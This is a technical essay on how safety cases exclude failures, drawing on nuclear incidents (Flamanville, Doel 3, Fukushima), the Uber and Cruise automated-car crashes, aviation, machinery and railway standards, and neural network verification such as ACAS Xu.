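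The compromise treated a break as possible, if only for four years, so EDF also had to analyse what would happen after one. Nobody had designed the plant with that in mind. ASN's technical notice listed some possible consequences. Escaping steam could wreck nearby equipment and damage the buildings, and a pressure wave could strike the inside of the steam generators. The reactor would also cool suddenly, which could strengthen the chain reaction enough to damage the fuel.

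EDF wanted to leave out of its studies the possibility that a shut-off valve on the neighbouring steam generator might fail to close, although a break would probably damage that valve. No one had studied a break in the space between the containment walls, which is full of pipes and cables, and engineers would first have had to develop methods for doing so. EDF could have argued that the welds would be under less strain in the first few years, but it did not. ASN doubted that EDF could make a convincing case, let alone finish it sooner than the repair, which EDF thought possible by the end of 2022.

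ASN therefore still required EDF to repair the eight welds between the walls before start-up. EDF had already decided in 2018 to repair the other welds on the steam lines, more than 50 of them according to ASN. *Nuclear Engineering International* reported that EDF expected to load fuel at the end of 2022, after repairing the eight welds. If ASN rejected its repair method, a fallback plan would cost another €400 million and delay the start until 2024. EDF loaded the fuel in May 2024.

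The same reactor's vessel also had a quality problem. Tests in 2015 revealed that parts of the steel in its top and bottom heads contained too much carbon, which makes steel less tough. After more tests, ASN accepted the vessel in 2017 but limited how long EDF could use the top head, because EDF had not shown that it could inspect that part adequately in service.

### Doel 3 and Tihange 2

In June 2012, inspectors used ultrasound to examine the pressure vessel of Doel 3, which had been in service for 30 years. They were looking for cracks under its lining, a defect known from the French plant at Tricastin, and found none. But they detected several thousand signs of flaws in the steel itself, nearly parallel to the surface of the wall, according to *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015) by FANC, the Belgian nuclear regulator. In September, inspectors found similar flaws,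 though fewer, in the vessel of Tihange 2. Electrabel, which operated both reactors, kept them shut down.

The most likely cause was hydrogen flaking, in which hydrogen trapped during manufacture produces small cracks inside the steel. Such flaws are less dangerous than their number suggests, because pressure in a vessel stretches the wall along its surface and barely pulls open cracks parallel to that surface. The σ in the formula for the critical crack depth is therefore low. According to a later review (FANC, 2015), FANC was also reassured in 2013 that the flaws still looked like typical hydrogen flakes after three decades of operation. It let both reactors restart that June, on condition that Electrabel completed further tests.

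In early 2014, two of those tests cast doubt on the safety case. One suggested that the ultrasonic equipment had not characterised the flaws accurately. The other used a piece of steel called VB395, which came from a rejected steam generator and also contained hydrogen flakes. Electrabel had treated it as representative of the two vessels, but radiation made it more brittle than expected. Electrabel shut both reactors down again, ahead of their planned outages.

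When FANC approved a second restart in November 2015, it had better evidence on both points. Inspectors had scanned the vessels again with a formally qualified procedure and a more sensitive probe. They reported many more flaws than before, and Electrabel had to assume larger ones in its calculations. But when analysts applied the same settings to the data from 2012 and 2014, they saw no sign of growth. FANC considered VB395 an outlier, but Electrabel still included its extra embrittlement in the predictions for the vessels, so the safety case did not depend on dismissing that result.

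A deliberately pessimistic calculation then showed that more than 99.75% of the flaw configurations were harmless, and Electrabel analysed the rest in more detail. FANC also commissioned an independent review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which repeated the structural calculations with its own software and found ample margins (*ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2*). FANC required another ultrasonic inspection after the next operating cycle, and then at least one every three years.

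FANC's *Doel 3* (2015), the report of an international board of experts, includes a minority concern about the margins in the toughness assumed for the new vessels. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament published a critical commentary, *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS*.

FANC had accepted the kind of argument that ASN later rejected, that steel of lower quality than intended was still good enough. The Belgian evidence was stronger in one respect, because inspectors could locate and measure the flaws in the actual vessels, whereas the French tests provided little information about the actual welds. EDF could replace eight welds, but Electrabel could not realistically replace a pressure vessel, so FANC had to accept the argument or keep the reactors closed. A reviewer should be wary when a regulator has no other option, since that gives everyone a reason to find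 the argument convincing.

By November 2015, Doel 3 had been out of service for about 32 months and Tihange 2 for about 29, although planned outages would have taken up some of that time.

### What went wrong and what inspection could find

An exclusion can fail because someone misjudged the hazard, because the manufacturer did not achieve the required quality, or because a new form of degradation appeared in service. The hazard was misjudged at Fukushima, while Flamanville is an example of poor quality. The Belgian case is mixed. If the flakes date from manufacture, the vessels were already below the required quality when they entered service, and inspectors at the factory either missed the flaws or accepted them. Only the unexpected embrittlement would have been new degradation, and it appeared in a test sample, not in the vessels.

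Inspection found the Belgian flaws, but only after 30 years and during a search for something else. It was less useful for the French welds, because ultrasound and similar methods detect cracks and cavities, and a weld without either can still be brittle. The evidence against those welds came from manufacturing records and destructive tests on sample welds, and some of the deviations were discovered only when ASN and IRSN reviewed EDF's file in 2018. Embrittlement by radiation is also hard to detect from outside, so engineers test for it by irradiating samples and breaking them.

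The evidence that Fukushima Daiichi's exclusion was wrong came from a calculation and from floods at other plants. A storm surge flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, and the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at Madras in 2004. Inspecting Fukushima Daiichi could not have revealed the mistake, because it was about how high the sea could rise. The operators of a learned system would likewise have to watch its surroundings as well as the system itself.

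### Whether anyone can verify extreme reliability

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues that mistakes like these are to be expected. In *Empires built on sand* (2020), he and M. V. Ramana of the University of British Columbia examined the American approval of the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor. They quote the company's estimates that the core would melt about once in 2.4 million years of operation and that a large release of radioactive material would occur about once in 27 million years. Nobody can check these figures against experience, because the world has too few reactors and their designs differ too much.

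Engineers therefore have to infer the reliability of the whole reactor from tests on its parts and models of how the parts interact. Small errors in those tests and models hardly matter for a modest claim. But a claim of one failure in a million years is wrong by a factor of a hundred if engineers overlook a single mechanism that destroys a reactor once in 10,000 years. To support such a claim, they have to be right about metal fatigue, the diligence of operators, local earthquakes and the future climate for decades. Downer and Ramana add that gaps in engineers' knowledge also make the reactor less safe, because engineers would have used that knowledge to design it better.

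The AP1000 example also complicates the preference for safety measures that need no power or operators. In an emergency, water from a tank in the reactor's roof runs down over the steel containment, and a natural draught of air carries the heat away. This design has fewer pumps and valves that could fail, but engineers have decades of experience with those and much less with this kind of cooling system.

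Downer and Ramana also object to stating an extreme probability and the confidence in it separately. They write that it would be almost nonsensical to be 99.9999999% certain that a reactor will not fail but only 80% certain of that number. The number should already include the doubt about it, since even a little doubt about an argument can raise the overall estimate a hundredfold, as in the earlier example. An assessor can still work out the failure rate and the confidence separately, as long as the safety case does not present the rate alone as the risk.

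Downer's book *Rational Accidents* extends the argument to other technologies, such as deep-sea drilling platforms, and uses civil aviation to explain how engineers can sometimes achieve reliability they could not have proved in advance.

*Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (Collins, 2022), by a blogger who says he spent his whole career in the nuclear industry, replies to an earlier paper by Downer about Fukushima. Collins agrees with Downer that nobody can calculate a failure probability as low as one in a million per year, because nobody can list every way a reactor might fail. He guesses that the limit is around one in 10,000. By his count, core meltdowns have occurred more often than that, at over a hundred times the rate claimed for new designs.

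Collins nevertheless thinks the calculations are worth doing. Even if the final figure is unreliable, they expose the weakest sequences of events and help engineers decide how many pumps and valves a plant needs. He also does not think engineers could avoid the problem by giving up probabilities, because a conventional calculation of strength or margin also fails if nobody thought of the condition that destroys the plant. Fukushima supports this point, because its designers took the 3.1 metres from a historical record rather than a calculated probability.

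Regulators can partly answer the criticism by saying that they do not rely on such figures. The IAEA requires an engineering argument as well, and FANC notes that the Belgian authorities do not usually take probabilistic calculations of a vessel's integrity into account. This does not answer the objection about things nobody thought of. The problem at Flamanville arose because Framatome had not told a supplier what to do, not because a failure rate was wrong.

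Collins and Downer disagree most about what to do next. Collins wants engineers to learn from each accident and carry on, as they do with dams and bridges. He points to the 1975 dam failures in Henan, China, which killed an estimated 230,000 people without turning the public against dams. If he is right, a meltdown is terrible but tolerable, and designers should plan for it instead of excluding it. Downer and Ramana think the costs of a major nuclear accident are too high for any society to accept. In that case, learning from accidents cannot justify an exclusion, because even the first accident would be unacceptable.

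## Finding the exclusions in a case and deciding which are allowed

The French regulator could challenge the exclusion at Flamanville because EDF had written it down. Nobody can challenge a silent exclusion, where the designers take for granted that a failure will not happen and so leave it out of the analysis and the safety case without ever deciding to. Silent exclusions contributed to two crashes of automated cars that investigators have described in detail.

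### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of what the software computed. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

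The software predicted an object's path from its recent movements and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane, but a pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal. The software could have predicted that the woman would cross only from her movements, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as a pedestrian, instead switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and it discarded her earlier movements at each change. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane.

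The software placed the woman squarely in the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact. She was about 22 metres away, and the car needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s². Uber's engineers had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because they worried about false alarms. They also programmed it not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. They relied on the operator instead, but the operator was looking down towards her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

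Uber's software assumed that people cross the road only at crosswalks, and nobody seems to have written that assumption down. In the NTSB's words, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Yet Uber knew about the hazard. Its operators had met people crossing elsewhere, Uber trained them to expect it, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. It had written down its assumption that the operator would be attentive, in procedures that told operators to watch the road and keep their hands close to the wheel. But it did not adequately check that they did so, although it had the tools. Writing down an assumption therefore achieves little unless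 someone is responsible for keeping it true.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses two reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but one wheel was slipping against her legs, and the software registered a fault in the car's motion and stopped the car.

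The pedestrian survived. According to the technical findings summarised in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

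The unstated exclusion here was a person under the car after a collision. The designers wanted the car to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk in that condition need not be minimal. The name may have made it harder to notice that the manoeuvre could itself be dangerous. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so a short wait would have let them see what had happened. Koopman concludes that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath.

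According to Koopman, Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such a collision. The chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" when he explained why the rest of the fleet kept driving. The exact sequence was rare, with a second car, a stationary pedestrian and a deflection into the next lane. But any accident is rare when described in enough detail, just as a designer can make a pipe fault look rare by dividing it into four. The failure that needed considering was the car moving with a person beneath it, and a person can end up there in many ways.

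In San Francisco the investigators found no hardware or software fault, and in Tempe the car's computer reported no failure of any sensor or system. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency: the system works as designed, but the design is not good enough for the situation. Engineers who looked only for broken parts would have missed both exclusions.

### Finding silent exclusions

One of the oldest hazard analysis methods for finding such assumptions is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry. A team describes how each part of a system should behave and then applies guide words to the description, such as "no", "more", "late", "reverse" and "other than". Applying "other than" to "pedestrians cross at crosswalks" makes the team consider people who cross somewhere else. Applying "no" to "the software keeps a record of each object's movements"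 makes them consider what the car does when the record disappears. Considering either case would have led Uber's engineers towards the problem in Tempe.

Guide words work best when a team already has a clear description of each part. For systems in which software gives the commands, many engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They list the commands that a controller can give and consider four ways in which each could be unsafe. For the command "pull over after a collision", the results might be:

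- The controller does not give the command, and the car blocks traffic or an ambulance.
- It gives the command when a person is under the car.
- It gives the command too early, before anyone has looked at the scene.
- It carries on with the manoeuvre for too long, although something is dragging.

The analysts then work out what false information could lead the controller to act this way. In San Francisco, the car wrongly concluded that it had been in a side impact. STPA suits learned systems well because a command can be unsafe even when no part has broken. The first item also suggests how Cruise may have arrived at its design. Critics had attacked the company for robotaxis that stopped and blocked the streets, and Koopman thinks this pressure could explain why the car was so quick to move.

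A reviewer can check a finished safety case by supposing, for each claim, that all the evidence is true but the claim is false, and then trying to explain how. For example, a case might cite a thousand successful tests as evidence that a car does not hit people crossing the road. The claim could still be false if everyone in the tests used a crosswalk, or if the software does not recognise a person with a bicycle as a pedestrian. Each explanation reveals an assumption that belongs in the case.

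The reviewer should also read documents that the designers did not write. Training manuals, incident reports and traffic laws describe hazards that other people have thought worth preparing for. If operators train for a hazard that is absent from the design analysis, it is probably a silent exclusion. A reviewer could have found one at Uber by comparing the operators' training with the design analysis. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down, but the Cruise car sped up by about 8 mph while the woman was walking through its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would be gone when the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left the car less time to react when she came back.

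None of these methods guarantees a complete list, because people still have to think of the answers. The team will dismiss many of the possibilities that come up, some within seconds. Each time it dismisses a catastrophic one, it makes an exclusion and should record a more specific reason than "insane hypothetical".

### A form for stating an exclusion

A reviewer can judge an exclusion more easily if its author has to state it in a fixed form. Six entries are enough. Here they are for the short robot arm, whose controller may be a learned one:

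| Entry | Short robot arm |
|---|---|
| Failure | The arm strikes a worker. |
| Conditions | The arm has its standard gripper, and nobody is inside the wall while the arm has power. |
| Mechanism that precludes the failure | The arm reaches 1.5 metres from its base, and the wall keeps workers at least 3 metres from the base. |
| Evidence | Measurements of the reach with the gripper fitted, a survey of the wall, and a load test of the bolts that hold the base. |
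| Owner | The site's safety engineer, who must approve any change to the gripper, the base or the wall. |
| Observation that would refute it | A longer gripper on the arm, a loose bolt, a gap in the wall, or a person inside the wall while the arm has power. |

The second entry shows that the example makes an exclusion without stating it. A mechanic has to go inside the wall to repair the arm, so the distance of 3 metres protects workers only during normal operation. The safety case needs an ordinary hazard analysis for maintenance that includes a lock on the power supply and considers who holds the key. The first entry shows that the stated exclusion is narrow, because the arm could still throw a heavy part over the wall.

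The mechanism is the hardest entry to fill in for a learned system. "It did not happen in a million trials" belongs under evidence, because it doesn't explain why the failure cannot happen in the next trial. Uber's engineers could not have named a mechanism that stopped their car from hitting people away from crosswalks. Their operators had already reported people crossing there, which refuted the assumption that nobody did.

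The owner should be a person or a post, not a whole company, and needs the authority to stop the system if someone reports the refuting observation. Otherwise the report may go to people who cannot act on it.

### The aviation test

A regulator or reviewer has to decide whether to accept each stated exclusion. The IAEA prefers exclusions based on physical impossibility, as with the short arm, but other industries have their own tests.

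By contrast, under the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), manufacturers of large aeroplanes had to assume that any single element could fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and the aeroplane still had to be able to land safely. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) replaced that guidance but kept single failures as the normal assumption. It explains how to comply with rule 25.1309, under which no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. Manufacturers may propose other methods of compliance.

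Under a narrow exception in the 2024 guidance, a manufacturer may disregard a failure if "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that it would not occur. The exception still applies to a part that could fail only in an unrelated event that would itself be catastrophic, such as a bracket that could break only after the wing had come off. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to make this judgement, so even a calculated failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour would not justify using the exception.

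The FAA applies the exception strictly even to metal parts. A strut in a control system may meet every requirement for resistance to fatigue and damage. For most such parts, the FAA does not accept this alone as a reason to assume that the part will not fail, because it could fail from a cause that those requirements do not address.

A learned component passes this test only if experienced engineers would agree, without relying on test statistics, that a dangerous output would not occur. They could conceivably agree on this for a very small network. If a network has two inputs and one output, an engineer can plot its output over the whole input range and check every region. No careful engineer would say the same of a large network that interprets camera images, because such networks can rely on cues like the snow behind the bears.

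Duplicating the network would not help much, because the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two copies of one trained network will make the same mistake on the same image. Two networks trained on the same images may also make the same mistakes, so the manufacturer would need evidence that they fail in different situations.

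The weakness of the aviation test is that it depends on what experts believe. The scientists who dismissed the possibility of a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima were knowledgeable and experienced too. Agreement among experts is good evidence when they have seen many similar parts succeed and fail under many conditions. Experts have had little time to gain that experience with learned systems, which also change with every round of training.

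The FAA also exempts certain escape equipment and emergency lighting from part of the rule, because evacuations differ too much for anyone to calculate how likely each kind is. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. A robotaxi regulator could similarly forbid a car to move after a collision until a person has checked underneath it, so that nobody would have to agree on how often people end up under the car.

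### The machinery test

Engineers who design the safety controls of factory machines can claim a "fault exclusion", which means that they need not consider a particular fault in a particular component. DOLD, a manufacturer of safety relays, describes this in its glossary entry *Fault exclusion* as a compromise between safety requirements and the theoretical possibility of a fault. The rules are in the standard ISO 13849. The draft of a new edition of its second part, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), lists common components with the faults that engineers may exclude and the conditions for doing so. A few examples show how specific the lists are:

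| Component | Exclusion allowed | Exclusion not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Shaft or screw | Fracture, with suitable material, generous dimensions and proper manufacture, for a specified lifetime | |
| Cable | Short circuit between two wires, for example if the cable is fixed in place and protected from damage | Broken wire |
| Resistor | Short circuit, for certain types of construction | Broken connection |
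| Programmable or complex chip | | Any listed fault, including software faults |

Engineers can rule out a short circuit in a suitable type of resistor because little in its construction could bridge the two ends, but they can't rule out an open circuit because a connection can always break. They have to justify and document every exclusion, and each exclusion holds only while the part operates within its ratings.

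A change elsewhere can also invalidate an exclusion. Components with lead-free finishes can grow tin whiskers, thin needles of metal up to several hundred micrometres long that may cause a short circuit. If the risk of whiskers is high, ISO considers the exclusion of a short circuit across a resistor useless, even though the resistor is as good as before. The owner of an exclusion therefore has to track changes in manufacturing as well as failures in service.

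ISO is also stricter when more depends on the safety function. At the highest of its five performance levels, engineers may not exclude mechanical or electrical faults in position switches and must install a second channel instead. Emergency stop buttons are a partial exception, if engineers account for a maximum number of operations. A reactor's pressure vessel, by contrast, has no second channel.

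The lists contain no exclusion for a learned controller, because it runs on a complex chip. ISO counts a chip as complex if it has more than 1,000 gates or 24 pins. ISO acknowledges that this limit is arbitrary, but a chip that runs a neural network exceeds it many times over. Engineers may depart from the lists if they document a technical justification. For a learned controller, they would have to explain why none of its faults matters, including faults in what it learned, and the lists contain no precedent for this.

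The same draft shows how engineers can sometimes avoid the problem. Some sets of pneumatic valves contain a digital communication unit, which is too complex to count as a well-tried component, but ISO accepts the whole set as well-tried on three conditions. The valves themselves must be well-tried, they must go to a safe state when the power is off, and the engineers must be able to exclude an electrical connection between the power supply and the communication wiring. Then no message from the unit can keep the valves open after someone has cut the power. Because the argument relies on the wiring and springs, it doesn't require the digital unit to work correctly.

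### The railway test

iTeh's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) describes a new edition of EN 50129, the European standard that railway signalling engineers use. The engineers may let a single component perform a safety function if all its credible failures are harmless. They have to justify any claim that a dangerous failure is not credible from the component's physical properties. *prEN 50126-4* (2012), a draft of a related railway standard, has one procedure for integrated circuits and another for components with "inherent physical properties".

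The traditional example of such a component is the signalling relay, a switch that allows a train to proceed only while a current flows through its coil. If the current stops, gravity pulls the contacts apart and the signal goes to red. One of the contacts contains carbon, which does not weld to metal, so the contacts cannot easily fuse in the dangerous position. Because of gravity and the choice of material, nearly all of the relay's possible failures stop trains.

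For a learned component to pass this test, its errors would have to be harmless for a reason as dependable as gravity, and training doesn't provide one. A network that learned when to stop a train can stop it unnecessarily or fail to stop it when it should, and its developers can only make one of these errors less frequent than the other. They could put a fixed limit on what the network's output can do, but then the limit would pass the test rather than the network.

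### What AI safety standards say about exclusion

Three standards documents deal directly with AI and safety, and none of them has anything comparable to the machinery lists. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, comes closest to dealing with silent exclusions. Koopman was its main author. The standard requires a safety case and contains long lists of hazards, faults and pitfalls for developers to consider. For most items, developers have to either address the item or give a reason for leaving it out, so an assessor can see many of the exclusions. UL 4600 sets no general threshold for how good a reason must be, so the developer and the assessor have to settle that between them.

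ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It builds on earlier standards for faults in vehicle electronics and for functional insufficiencies. Developers have to specify what the AI must do, show that their data suit the purpose, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard assumes that a learned component will sometimes be wrong and that the rest of the vehicle must handle those errors. This assumption is sensible for most errors, but the standard gives little guidance to someone who wants to claim that a particular error cannot occur.

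ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, is a technical report and contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but known additional methods can make up the difference. For Class III, nobody has identified sufficient methods. The report also grades each use of AI by how much it can affect safety. In the lowest grade, the AI cannot affect safety because engineers have separated it from everything that does.

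That lowest grade is the closest the three documents come to an exclusion, and it depends on the separation, not on how well the AI performs. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, meant to turn the report's descriptions into requirements. Developers who want to exclude a failure of a learned component still have to make the argument themselves.

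## Justifying an exclusion by design

Designers of a learned system can argue in four ways that a failure cannot happen. From strongest to weakest:

- They remove the means, so that the learned component has no actuator, energy or access that could cause the harm.
- They bound the component's output with a simple conventional limit.
- They prove that the trained network never produces the dangerous output.
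- They rely on training to make the failure absent.

The order reflects how much each argument depends on what the component has learned. If engineers replaced a robot arm's learned controller, the arm would still lack any motor left out of its design, and a limit on the controller's output would still hold. But they would have to repeat any proof about the network, and evidence about the old training would no longer count. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for ONR, recommends a similar order of work, in which engineers analyse the hazards of the whole system before those of the AI component.

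### Removing the means of harm

The short robot arm cannot strike a worker because it lacks the reach. Designers can also limit an arm's energy. Suppose an arm swings only horizontally, its moving parts weigh 4 kg, and its gears limit it to 0.25 m/s. Its kinetic energy is then at most ½ × 4 × 0.25² = 0.125 joules, about that of a tennis ball dropped from 22 centimetres. No output of the controller could make a blow from this arm dangerous. But a slow arm with a strong motor could still crush a hand against a table, so the designers have excluded only injury from impact. To exclude crushing, they would also need a weak motor.

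This kind of argument is easiest to set up before the design is settled. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus. On a street it needs learned perception to avoid pedestrians and other vehicles, but on its own isolated track it doesn't. The bus can then go only where the track goes, and removing a means of failure usually makes a system less useful.

Designers can overlook the people who act on a system's output. A learned system that only recommends valve settings has no actuator of its own, but it effectively controls the valves if operators follow every recommendation. Access can also be restored later, more easily by changing a network permission, which takes an administrator a minute, than by installing a missing cable. The argument covers only what the system can reach, so it doesn't address whether a general-purpose AI model lacks a dangerous capability,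 which depends on what the model learned.

### Bounding the output

Some components have to control machinery that could cause harm in order to do their job. The designers can put a conventional limiter between the component and the machinery, such as a device that reduces any speed command above 0.25 m/s to 0.25 m/s. They have to show that every command passes through the limiter and that no command within the limit can cause the harm.

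*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives such a condition for automatic emergency braking. If *S* is the set of safe states and EB(*S*) is the set of states that braking can lead to from *S*, then EB(*S*) must lie within *S*. A limit on a learned component must meet the same condition for every command it allows, so that the system stays safe whatever the component outputs.

An unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a block of airspace can meet this condition. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a conventional navigation system can track its position while a conventional guidance system overrides the learned controller at the boundary, so the argument doesn't depend on how the controller works. Suppose the aircraft flies at 20 m/s, can slow down at 4 m/s², and takes a second to respond. It covers 20 metres before it begins to slow and another 50 before it stops, so the override has to act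 at least 70 metres from the boundary, or earlier in a tailwind.

The approach fails when the same command is safe in one situation and deadly in another. A car can safely drive at 30 mph on an empty road but not towards a child. A limit that accounts for the child needs her position, which usually comes from a learned perception system. If that system misses her, even a perfectly engineered limit will let the car drive on.

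A crude limit can sometimes work without learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers could provide strong assurance for an emergency brake that uses a simple radar sensor, within a narrow set of conditions such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But the brake would not address other hazards, and an unnecessary stop might cause a rear-end collision. A limit that intervenes during operation is a kind of runtime monitor, and it can fail like any other equipment.

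### What a neural network verifier does

If designers can neither remove the means nor find a workable limit, they can try to prove something about the network itself. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to that sum. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

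A verifier is a program that takes a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a required property ψ of the output, and tries to establish that

for every *x* in *X*, ψ(*f*(*x*)) is true.

It searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* for which the property is false. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in *X*, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

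The search is hard because each ReLU unit can be in two states, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many verifiers therefore calculate a range that is certain to contain the output. This range may be too wide to be useful, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows with a small example. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds them. The output is always 2*x*₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. But a verifier that treats the sum and the difference as independent finds that each lies between −2 and 2, and concludes that the output lies between −4 and 4. If the safety limit is 3, the verifier cannot confirm that the output stays within it.

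The verifier can, however, split the range of *x*₂ in half. When *x*₂ lies between 0 and 1, the sum lies between −1 and 2 and the difference between −2 and 1, so the output lies between −3 and 3. The other half gives the same result, so the limit holds over the whole range. An incomplete verifier stops at the first bounds and may return "unknown". A complete verifier keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

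### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft to avoid collisions. Its developers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

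Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. Until then, specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex, their verifier, puts off deciding which state a ReLU unit is in until it has to, and often needed to split on only about a tenth of the units. Seven of the properties show the range of results:

| Property | Result | Total run time |
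|---|---|---|
| When the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| When the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never issues "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
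| When the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network issues "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| When the aircraft are far apart vertically, the network never issues a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | |
| In that situation, after "weak left", the network issues "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

The remaining three properties each concerned one network, and all held. The counterexample in the last row exposed a disagreement with the original table, which the researchers planned to correct by retraining. Retraining changes the weights, so every proof about that network would have to be repeated. After the 35 failures in the second row, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable after all, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. They may well have been right, but a reviewer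 should ask for an independent reason when someone drops a safety property after the system has failed it.

Designers can also enforce such properties. *Reluplex* analyzed networks as trained, whereas *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes an extra step that changes any output that would violate the safety constraints. With this step, all 45 networks satisfied their constraints and lost accuracy only where it directly conflicted with safety. Because the step restricts the output, it doesn't require a proof about the original network.

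### Falling back on the original table

In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues combined a network with parts of the original ACAS Xu table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Damour's team divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's possible advisories in each box were consistent with the table. The team kept the table's entries for every box where the verifiers could not confirm this. In flight, the software uses the table if the encounter falls into one of those boxes, and the network otherwise.

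With this design, a failed proof increases memory use but does not reduce safety. The team had to keep less than 200 kB of table entries, but it had simplified the problem by fixing the speeds of both aircraft and considering only encounters in which the aircraft had no time left before losing vertical separation.

Christensen and colleagues built similar hybrids for two simplified, open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They treated the possible encounters as a finite grid and ran the networks on every point, about 2 million for turns and 36 million for climbs and descents, so they did not need a verifier. On average, the networks agreed with the tables at 99.65% of points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents, and the hybrids stored the correct answers for the rest. The hybrids took up about 5 MiB for turns and 223 MiB for climbs and descents.

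The guarantee applies only to the grid points. For an encounter between them, the software uses the advisory for the nearest point, and the check does not show that this advisory suits the actual encounter. The simplified system for turns also fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full system would have roughly 10,000 times as many points.

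They also point out that a poor network would be just as safe in such a hybrid, because the stored table would be larger. The safety comes from the table, and the network only saves memory. It may not be needed even for that, since *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), a preprint from Toulouse, describes a way to compress the tables without changing any of their answers. ACAS Xu is unusual in having a complete table of correct answers. Developers generally train a network because nobody can write such a table.

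### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Eleven took part in 2026, when the test problems still included ACAS Xu, but also large image classifiers and a vision transformer, a type of network common in current image recognition.

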